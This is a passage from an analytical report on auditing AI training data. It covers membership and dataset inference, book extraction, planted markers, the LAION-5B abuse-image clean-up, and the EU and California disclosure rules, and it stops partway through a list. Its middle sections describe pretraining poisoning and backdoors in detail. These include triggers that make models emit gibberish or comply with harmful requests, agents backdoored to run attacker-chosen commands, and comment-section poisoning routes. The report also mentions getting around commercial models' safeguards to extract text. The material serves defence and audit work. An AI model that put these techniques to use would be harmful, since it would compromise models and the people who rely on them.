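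An outsider's options depend on her access to the model. Many commercial models return only text. With an open-weight model, she can also compute the probability the model gave to each token, which most tests of whether a text was used in training need. Either way, she can test only for texts she already suspects were used.

### What membership inference measures

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested it on classifiers from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's (*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, 2016). One of their datasets was a set of hospital discharge records, where learning that a person is in the data reveals that they had a hospital stay.

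For a language model, the simplest test computes the loss on a text of L tokens:

loss = −(1/L) × sum of log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 means this probability was typically about 1 in 20. Training lowers the loss on documents in the corpus, so the tester guesses that a text was among them if its loss is below some threshold.

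Predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. To adjust for this, testers may subtract a second model's loss, divide by the text's compressed size, or count only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

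In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. They compared documents from the corpus with documents its makers had held back. With models of up to 12 billion parameters, no test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the best result for the largest model was 0.558.

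One reason is that developers usually train on most documents only once, and the trace of each document fades as training continues. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on the same data several times, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

Training text is also hard to separate from other text. In the average held-back Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%. Conversely, a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out.

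Duan and colleagues measured how easily small edits hide a training text. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 10% of held-back texts. When they replaced a single random token in each training text, the test flagged fewer than 1% of the edited texts. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged between 2.3% and 8.2%. The test could therefore be less likely to flag a lightly revised edition of the novelist's book than a book the model never trained on.

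### Tests that detected the date

Some earlier papers reported AUCs above 0.7 using training texts from before the model's cutoff date and non-training texts from after it. When Duan and colleagues did the same, with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as the non-training texts, the best AUC for the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model was the same, but the newer articles contained new names and topics. The researchers do not claim that dates explain all of the earlier results.

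*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared old Wikipedia articles that Pythia had not trained on with articles from after 2023. A well-known test for whether a text was in the training data separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, although Pythia had trained on neither. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six datasets that researchers had used for such tests. In all six, a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, found strong differences between the texts labelled as training data and the rest.

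Researchers now know about the problem, but some still use cutoff dates. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) includes a test set whose unused books all date from after 2023 and a harder set that pairs different versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

### A much stronger attack

The poor results on Pythia might have meant only that the tests were weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) checked this with one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. For each text, the attacker then checks whether the target model's loss is more typical of the reference models that trained on it or of those that did not.

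Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and generally used 128 reference models per attack. After one pass over the recommended amount of data, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Ten passes raised the AUC to 0.797 for one model. A developer that repeats its best web pages, as the *Olmo 3* team did, therefore makes those pages easier to detect.

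Longer texts and texts from late in training were also easier to detect. But training the model on the same data in a different order could reverse the result for a single text. An outside auditor would do worse, because nobody outside a frontier lab can train 128 copies of its model on known halves of its data.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 documents

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 1% of the unused documents and 5% of the used ones:

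wrong flags = 9,900 × 1% = 99

right flags = 100 × 5% = 5

The test flags five of the 100 documents that the developer used. Only about one in 21 of its flags is correct, and the auditor can't tell which ones are.

Even a much more selective test has this problem. Half of the texts in the pool Hayes and colleagues used were training texts. Of the 1,000 with the highest scores for one model, 713 were training texts. If only one in 100 texts in the pool had been a training text, about one in 40 of those above the same threshold would have been.

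The auditor could instead look at the total number of flags.

| Documents used, out of 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Chance alone would typically move the total about 10 away from the expected 100. A total of 104 is therefore no evidence against the developer, while 500 would be overwhelming evidence. This holds only if the false-positive rate is 1%. If it is 5%, perhaps because the auditor set the threshold on a different kind of text, a developer that used none of the documents would also get about 500 flags.

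### Testing a whole dataset at once

Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has several documents.

In the version by Maini and colleagues, the author supplies a set of published texts that the developer may have used and a set of similar texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each text and uses part of each set to learn which scores distinguish the two. A statistical test then checks whether, on those scores, the remaining published texts look more like training data than the remaining drafts do.

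Maini and colleagues tried this on all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each set, the test detected training on every part at a significance level of 0.1, and it raised no false alarms when both sets were held-back text. For more than half of the parts, the test needed only about 100 texts. But the tester needs the model's loss, which the developer may refuse to provide.

The method is less dependable outside this setting. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied three dataset-level methods to 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 tests on parts of the Pile, but it missed the training data from Common Crawl in all four Pythia models.

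The false alarms are more worrying, because a developer could be falsely accused on the basis of a convincing p-value. OLMo 2, an earlier fully open model from the Allen Institute, trained on the training questions of one mathematics benchmark, and dataset inference detected this in all three sizes of the model. It also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks in all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had not trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect this happened because the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style.

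Another method in the study replaces the unused texts with imitations written by a language model. With 2,000 texts per dataset, the imitations were so poor that the test mostly detected the difference between real and synthetic writing. It gave 12 right answers out of 32, and 23 when the imitations came from a generator trained on far more text.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's text output. The tester asks the model for the next token twice, once with the passage alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to improve the prediction if the passage is new to the model and worsen it if the model has memorised the passage. The test uses 100 documents and 16 positions in each, so it takes at most 3,200 queries.

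On 11 models with known training data, the test's average AUC for whole datasets was 0.952. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unused datasets, it found 89% of the used ones. These are impressive figures for a test with so little access, but all the unused datasets dated from after the models' cutoffs. Lau and colleagues reasonably argue that a difference in date would not easily explain why extra context makes predictions worse, but the dates could still have had some effect.

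The test then failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly responded as chatbots instead of continuing the passage. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the developers had probably used scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because a very capable model predicts many passages correctly whether or not it trained on them.

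A developer can also use only part of a dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) acknowledges that its method fails if the developer trained on fewer than half the samples.

### Whether a positive test can be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more basic objection. To persuade a judge, the novelist has to show that her test would rarely flag a model trained without her book. The direct way to find out is to train the same model many times without the book and count how often the test flags it. She can't do this because she doesn't know what else was in the corpus, and she couldn't afford the training even if she did.

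The available substitutes all have weaknesses. Later books differ in date from the books being tested. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source years earlier and used neither group for training.

Even unpublished drafts, which look more promising, can be a poor comparison, because publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to Harry Potter, because the name appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

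This objection is weaker for a little-known novelist whom few people quote, although her drafts may still be less polished than the published text. It is also a reason not to treat the test as proof, but an investigator can still use a test with an uncertain error rate to decide where to look first.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to limit the share of false identifications among the flagged texts, but the tester needs a set of texts that the developer definitely did not use. *WildTrace* (2026), which tests detection on data from later stages of training, found that accuracy fell when the tester set the detection threshold using a different kind of text from the one being tested. A developer could provide suitable texts by setting aside a random sample of each dataset before training and giving it to the auditor, but a developer that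 is hiding a dataset won't hand over a sample of it.

### Passages the model can recite

Zhang and colleagues accept a long recited passage as sound evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by luck. They estimate the false-positive rate roughly as:

false-positive rate ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a passage has 50 tokens and its author had just two equally plausible choices for each, there are about 10¹⁵ possible passages. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the right passage by luck. The estimate does not apply to passages such as the numbers from one to 50, where only one continuation is plausible.

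Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers could extract nearly all of it from the first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models. Two continued a book's opening when asked. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two, and extraction did not always succeed.

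A model's failure to recite a book proves very little about whether it was trained on that book. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their attack had correctly identified. Even the easiest text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A vague bill of materials is harder to prove false than a detailed one. If a model recites a passage from a novel that isn't on the list, that may not show the list is false. When the list includes a web crawl of 200 million pages, the developer can reply that the passage came from a review or a pirate site in the crawl. The novelist can refute this only if the list names the individual documents or the developer lets someone search them.

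### Marker texts planted in advance

A rights holder can get a known error rate by planting a random marker before publication. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot and hides it in its articles. When a new model appears, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not train on the articles, the chosen string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a set of N strings, the chance that it lands in the top k is:

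false-positive rate = k / N

A place in the top ten would therefore happen by luck only 1% of the time. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the corpus, but the strings must be meaningless enough that nobody quotes them elsewhere.

Getting the model to learn the marker is harder. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted markers in 7,500 public-domain books and worked with a team training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. They varied the length of the markers and repeated each one up to 1,000 times within a single book. Training included two passes through the books.

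Markers that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable, but 100-token markers that appeared 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.748. Those repetitions add 100,000 tokens to a book, and the average book in the experiment had only 98,000 before they were added. Novelists would not add that much text to a printed book, although a website could hide it from human readers.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, spread a marker over many documents instead. They also examined BLOOM-176B, whose training data happened to contain hashes, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times. So few repetitions were probably enough because the model was much larger. They found that a bigger corpus weakens the signal but a bigger model can compensate.

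Ordinary cleaning can remove markers. The *Olmo 3* team, for example, cut repeated passages from its documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes markers that differ slightly from one another so that such a filter doesn't catch them, but acknowledges that a developer who set out to remove them probably could. Markers also can't help with books published before anyone thought of planting them, and a pirated scan of the novelist's book won't contain a marker placed on her website.

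### What an auditor can find without the developer's files

These results suggest roughly how an outside auditor would fare with different omissions from the example record.

| Omitted source | Best outside test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A very famous novel with many copies online | Extraction | Often detectable in a large model, though the text may come from a listed crawl |
| Thousands of similar documents from one archive | Dataset inference | Often detectable, if the auditor has the model's loss and closely matched unused texts |
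| Hundreds of articles with the same planted marker | Ranking the marker | Probably detectable in a large model, if cleaning leaves the marker in place |
| A little-known novel that appears once | Membership inference | Little better than guessing |
| A paraphrase of a private report | Membership inference | Probably missed |
| 500 malicious documents that nobody suspects | None | Missed |

An auditor with only the model can sometimes show that a list is false, but can't show that it is complete. It is hard to tell from outside whether the novelist's work was used, because it is a single book. With the developer's files, the auditor could search for a few of her sentences and find even a single copy, as anyone can already do with a fully open corpus. With the training logs, the auditor could also check whether the developer trained on that file and how many times.

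The developer could still hand over incomplete files, whether in a voluntary audit or under a court order. Outside tests can catch some omissions. If the model reproduces several pages of a novel that a search of the files can't find, the auditor knows that something is missing. For a source too small or too rare for the model to reproduce, the auditor would need evidence that ties the files to the finished model, such as a proof of the whole training run.

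## What a complete and true list would catch

Suppose the developer of the example corpus provides an accurate list of all 260 million documents, with their addresses, dates and hashes, and a proof of training that ties the list to the finished model. The hospital then has four of the five guarantees. The fifth is fitness, meaning that the data contain nothing harmful or unlawful. The list helps with fitness only if somebody knows what to look for.

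### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the non-profit research organisation LAION assembled LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. 404 Media reports that developers used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The index was public, so outsiders could check it without asking permission.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used exact and perceptual hashes to compare images from the index with lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child-protection organisations keep these lists as hashes so that others can search for the material without seeing it. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed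 matches where it could. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the search covered more than 32 million entries and found 1,008 validated images, which the researchers thought was probably a significant undercount.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes of known images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, plus 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It could do this because it had hashed its images in early 2023 to protect the dataset's integrity, after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap the images behind old addresses.

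The 16.2 million general hashes matched at most 1,147 links. Thiel's 3,114 hashes, which came from searching this dataset, matched 1,714. Even allowing for overlap, nearly half of the removals depended on Thiel's list. A likely reason is that an exact hash misses a known image once somebody has resized it.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the bound applies only to material that its partners knew about in July 2024, and many of the links were probably dead. It therefore doesn't contradict the researchers' view that 1,008 was an undercount. Neither figure covers images that nobody had reported. Human Rights Watch separately sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. These images were legal, so they were not on any list of known abuse material, and somebody had to find them another way.

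The clean-up needed an index of individual images and a catalogue of known bad ones. A bill of materials that listed only "LAION-5B" would have shown that a model used the dataset, but nobody could have used it to find the bad images. Similarly, an inventory became useful for Log4j once researchers had found the flaw. A complete list of documents would work equally well for any other harm that somebody can name, such as a website that attackers controlled for a week in March.

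Even known material is hard to detect without false alarms. In 2025 Amazon found 1,098,047 items of possible CSAM in data it had collected for AI training. It removed them all before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, or about one in 251. Deleting a million harmless items barely changes a corpus of billions, but reporting them makes investigators' work harder.

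### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Nobody has a similar catalogue of poisoned text, because an attacker can write new documents for each attack. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, a lot of text to get past a developer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain string appeared in its input.

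The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger, and with 250 documents the change was always far larger than people would need to notice it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The larger models saw far more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, which probably offset the dilution.

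The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results do not show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one may need more documents. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so no filter could remove them. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

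### Whether poisoned text gets through the filters

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a comment section would end up in a corpus. They multiplied three figures:

chance of inclusion = pages with comments × comments that survive text extraction × pages that pass the filters

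0.13% = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%

The 3.4% comes from a search for comment sections on 181,857 Common Crawl pages. To get the other figures, the researchers inserted test comments into saved copies of pages, to avoid disturbing real websites, and ran the copies through the extraction software and filters used for *Olmo 3*. About 29% of the pages passed the simple rules on length, repetition and symbols. Of those, 40% passed the English-language filter, and 47% of the pages still left passed the quality filter.

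The result is the chance that one attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds, not the share of a corpus that an attacker could poison. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would need nearly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues think automated posting makes this feasible, but they detected comment sections without testing whether the sites would have blocked automated posts. Another developer's filters might also remove more or less.

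Their method can also rule out an attack. They found that text in automated web adverts would not reach a corpus like this one, because the adverts load separately and Common Crawl does not save their content. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

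For a comment that got through, a complete bill of materials would correctly list the page's address, date and hash, but a reader could not tell from the entry that a stranger had written the page's last paragraph. Approving sources by reputation would not solve the problem, because the site might be a respected local newspaper. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers flag pages where anyone can post, filter the comments separately from the article, and compare snapshots of a page to see what has been added. A record with those flags would be more useful to an auditor than one that only named the site.

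### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers train a model on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers and, increasingly, tasks that a program can check. They usually control this data closely. If later training on clean data removed backdoors, the contents of the pretraining corpus would matter much less.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn it into an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose when it encountered a trigger.

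The backdoor survived all the later training. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The agent did as well as a clean one on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem.

The 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. The average success rate per try could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%, so the figure does not mean that the agent misbehaves nine times out of ten. Counting a request as a success if any try works is reasonable when an attacker needs only one success among many users.

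The study also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At the document lengths used, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with a rare string as the trigger, which worked much less well. With one training run at each level, the success rate over 32 tries was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. More poison should not make a backdoor weaker, so the difference between the last two figures is probably chance. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can reliably plant this kind of backdoor.

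### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The three studies give different answers on model size, which matters because the leading commercial models are much larger than any of those tested.

| Study | What stayed the same as models grew | Effect of size after pretraining | Effect of size after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Number of poisoned documents | About the same | Not tested |
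| Graf and colleagues | Poisoned share of the tokens | About the same with 0.1% poison, stronger with 0.001% | Weaker in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | Poisoned share and total tokens | No clear pattern | Stronger in larger models |

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When these texts made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to under 3. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

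Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all later training rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The middle figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but the overall rise is large.

The difference may come from the type of behaviour. Clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions, and learning to answer them may weaken a general bias towards certain companies. Clean fine-tuning data is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, so the model gets little practice in responding to it properly. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the same poison in both experiments. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the two studies overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters and their results still differ.

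*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured a different effect, the general loss of quality from corrupted text, and found that it depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. Developers of the largest models therefore can't assume that size protects their models, but there is not enough evidence to say how much more vulnerable it makes them.

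### How many documents an auditor would have to read

Suppose an attacker has got 250 documents into the example corpus, and the hospital hires an auditor with full access to it. The auditor reads a random sample. If N is the number of documents in the corpus, n the number the auditor reads and k the number of bad ones, then:

chance of reading at least one bad document ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

For a sample of 100,000 documents, n/N is about 0.000385 and the chance is about 9%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At three minutes each, this would take one person 77 years of full-time work.

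| Bad documents | Share of the corpus | Chance that a sample of 100,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 0.0001% | 9% | 3.1 million |
| 2,500 | 0.001% | 62% | 311,000 |
| 260,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 3,000 |

An attack as heavy as the one behind the 92.7% result would therefore be easy to find by random sampling. One person could check three thousand documents in about a month. But random checks would probably miss the 250-document attack.

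These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, they need to read twice as many documents. Reviewers will also flag some harmless documents by mistake. If they wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, a sample of 3.1 million would produce about 3,100 false alarms, while containing on average only about three of the 250 bad documents.

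A detailed record can make the search much smaller. Suppose the auditor suspects that the attacker used comment sections, and the record flags every page that has one. If 3.4% of the 200 million pages in the example crawl have comments, the auditor can sample from 6.8 million pages instead of 260 million documents. A sample of 81,000 pages would have a 95% chance of including a bad one, and would take one person about two years to read. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor could read all 6.8 million pages and find nothing.

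A classifier could read the whole corpus. If it caught all 250 bad documents and wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. The developer could still delete all 260,000 flagged documents without checking them, and lose only 0.1% of its data. The hard part is building a classifier that recognises poisoned text without examples of the attack. A classifier trained to spot gibberish would be little use against Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, which were written like ordinary technical notes.

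### When the documents do not give the behaviour away

An auditor who knows what the backdoor does might search the corpus for that behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around such a search. The method is meant to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, as a newspaper could with planted markers. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, puts neither in the dataset, and adds other texts designed to affect the model's weights much as the secret pair would.

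Planted texts making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response. A search of the corpus for that response would have found nothing. For the largest model, the chance of such a strong response without the planted texts was less than one in 10⁵⁵.

In the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, an ordinary quality filter would have removed the planted texts without anyone understanding their purpose. The texts are strings of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. The method also assumes that the dataset's owner knows the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could develop less conspicuous texts.

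Text written by another model is harder to judge, because it can pass on a trait that a reviewer would not find even by reading every line. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model then named the cat as its favourite animal more often, an effect they called subliminal learning.

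Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they fine-tuned models with LoRA's small added matrices but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test with wolves instead of cats, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the same instructions as in training. With no instructions, it was only 12.9%. Since pretraining changes all the weights, these results are somewhat reassuring for a pretraining corpus, although the experiments involved only fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

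But somebody who wants to pass on a trait may be able to make it harder to remove. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Even a defender who knew exactly how the poison entered the dataset could not filter it out. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well as its data.

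For model-generated datasets, the name of the model that wrote the text may be more useful than the text itself. If someone later discovers that a model was compromised, a developer can search its records for every dataset the model produced. The search would miss any of the model's text that entered the corpus unnoticed through a web crawl.

### Finding the affected models

After the discovery in LAION-5B, a company that kept a bill of materials for each of its models could have searched those lists to find which models had trained on the dataset. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By September 2024, the AI company Runway had removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, and Google had confirmed that the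 first version of its image generator Imagen used LAION data.

The search works only if the record has enough detail. The G7 list omits versions for datasets, so a developer that trained on the cleaned release could have the same entry as one that trained on the original. A company that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own photographs would also need Stable Diffusion's record. A host that deletes a model from its website cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

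The record can also help trace a problem to its cause. Suppose the hospital's assistant starts to recommend one company's drug whenever a certain phrase appears in a patient's notes. The developer can search the corpus for the phrase, see which websites the matching documents came from, and check those sites for more poisoned documents. Finding one, even by luck in a random sample, can lead the developer to the other 249. But if the phrase is common, the search may return thousands of harmless pages.

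In Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child-safety officials said Amazon had not disclosed where the abuse material came from, which could make it harder for police to find perpetrators and protect victims. Amazon responded, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned the national centre in 2024 that it would not have enough information for reports anyone could act on. An address and a date for each item would have given investigators a starting point. Amazon has since promised to include such information where it is available.

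### Repairing the dataset and the model

A dataset is fairly easy to repair. Anyone with a copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the cleaned version and delete the links that were removed. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, mostly because a classifier had rated the images as very likely to be unsafe, so users can't tell from the comparison which few led to abuse material. However, a dataset of links only has no central copy to correct, so every user has to delete them separately. The cleaned version can also become outdated when child-protection organisations add images to their lists.

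A model that has already learned from a bad document is much harder to repair. The most reliable fix is to retrain it from scratch without the document, and Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may require this. Retraining a large model could take months and be very expensive.

A developer that saved checkpoints and recorded the order of the documents could retrain from the last checkpoint before the model saw any of the bad ones. This avoids a lot of retraining if all 250 came from a dataset that the developer added near the end. If they are spread at random through the run, the first will typically appear after only about 0.4% of the training, so the developer would have to repeat nearly everything.

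Further training on clean data takes less compute but is less certain to work. It weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias towards certain companies in Graf's larger models, but left Hu's backdoor in place. A developer can't tell in advance which of these cases its own will resemble.

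Another option is unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents. A complete record would help the developer find the documents to target. Confirming that the repair worked is harder. If the poisoned documents contain the trigger, the developer can test whether the model still responds to it. A good result would not rule out a second trigger in documents that nobody has found, or a slightly different wording of the first that still works.

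Because of this uncertainty, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. The hospital could run the agent in an isolated environment, give it access only to the systems it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions would work against the backdoor in their study whether or not anyone found the documents that created it. They would help much less with an assistant that only gives advice, because a subtly biased recommendation looks like any other answer.

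## What the law requires, what developers publish, and why they disclose little

Tracing a poisoned document or a pirated book requires a list of what is in the corpus, and none of the leading AI companies publishes one. A European law and a Californian law now require them to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of documents. Many developers have given less detail than the laws appear to require.

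### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This requirement has applied to new models, including open-weight ones, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to the final tuning.

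How much a developer must reveal about a source depends on who collected the data. If the developer crawled websites itself, or had someone do it on its behalf, it must name the crawler, give the months of collection and list the top 10% of all domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Developers must name and link to "large" public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data they used in the same medium, such as text or images. They can describe smaller ones in general terms. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to confirm that licences exist and tick boxes for the media involved. They need to name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

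On the form, developers report the total size of their data in one of three bands, but not the proportions in which they mixed their sources. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the example corpus and the far larger *Olmo 3* mix would both fall in it.

These rules have a gap for Common Crawl. The Commission counts Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets, so a developer that uses them has to give a name and a link but no list of domains. The developer of the example corpus, whose 200 million web pages all come from Common Crawl, would therefore not have to list any domains. If a rights holder asks about an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that the developer answer but doesn't require it.

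The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and may omit information they can't reasonably provide if they explain why. The AI Office can object to an empty field in a summary, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

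### California's twelve topics

California's *Civil Code section 3111*, usually known by its bill number, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022, with exceptions for systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and for defence systems available only to federal bodies. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics:

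- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
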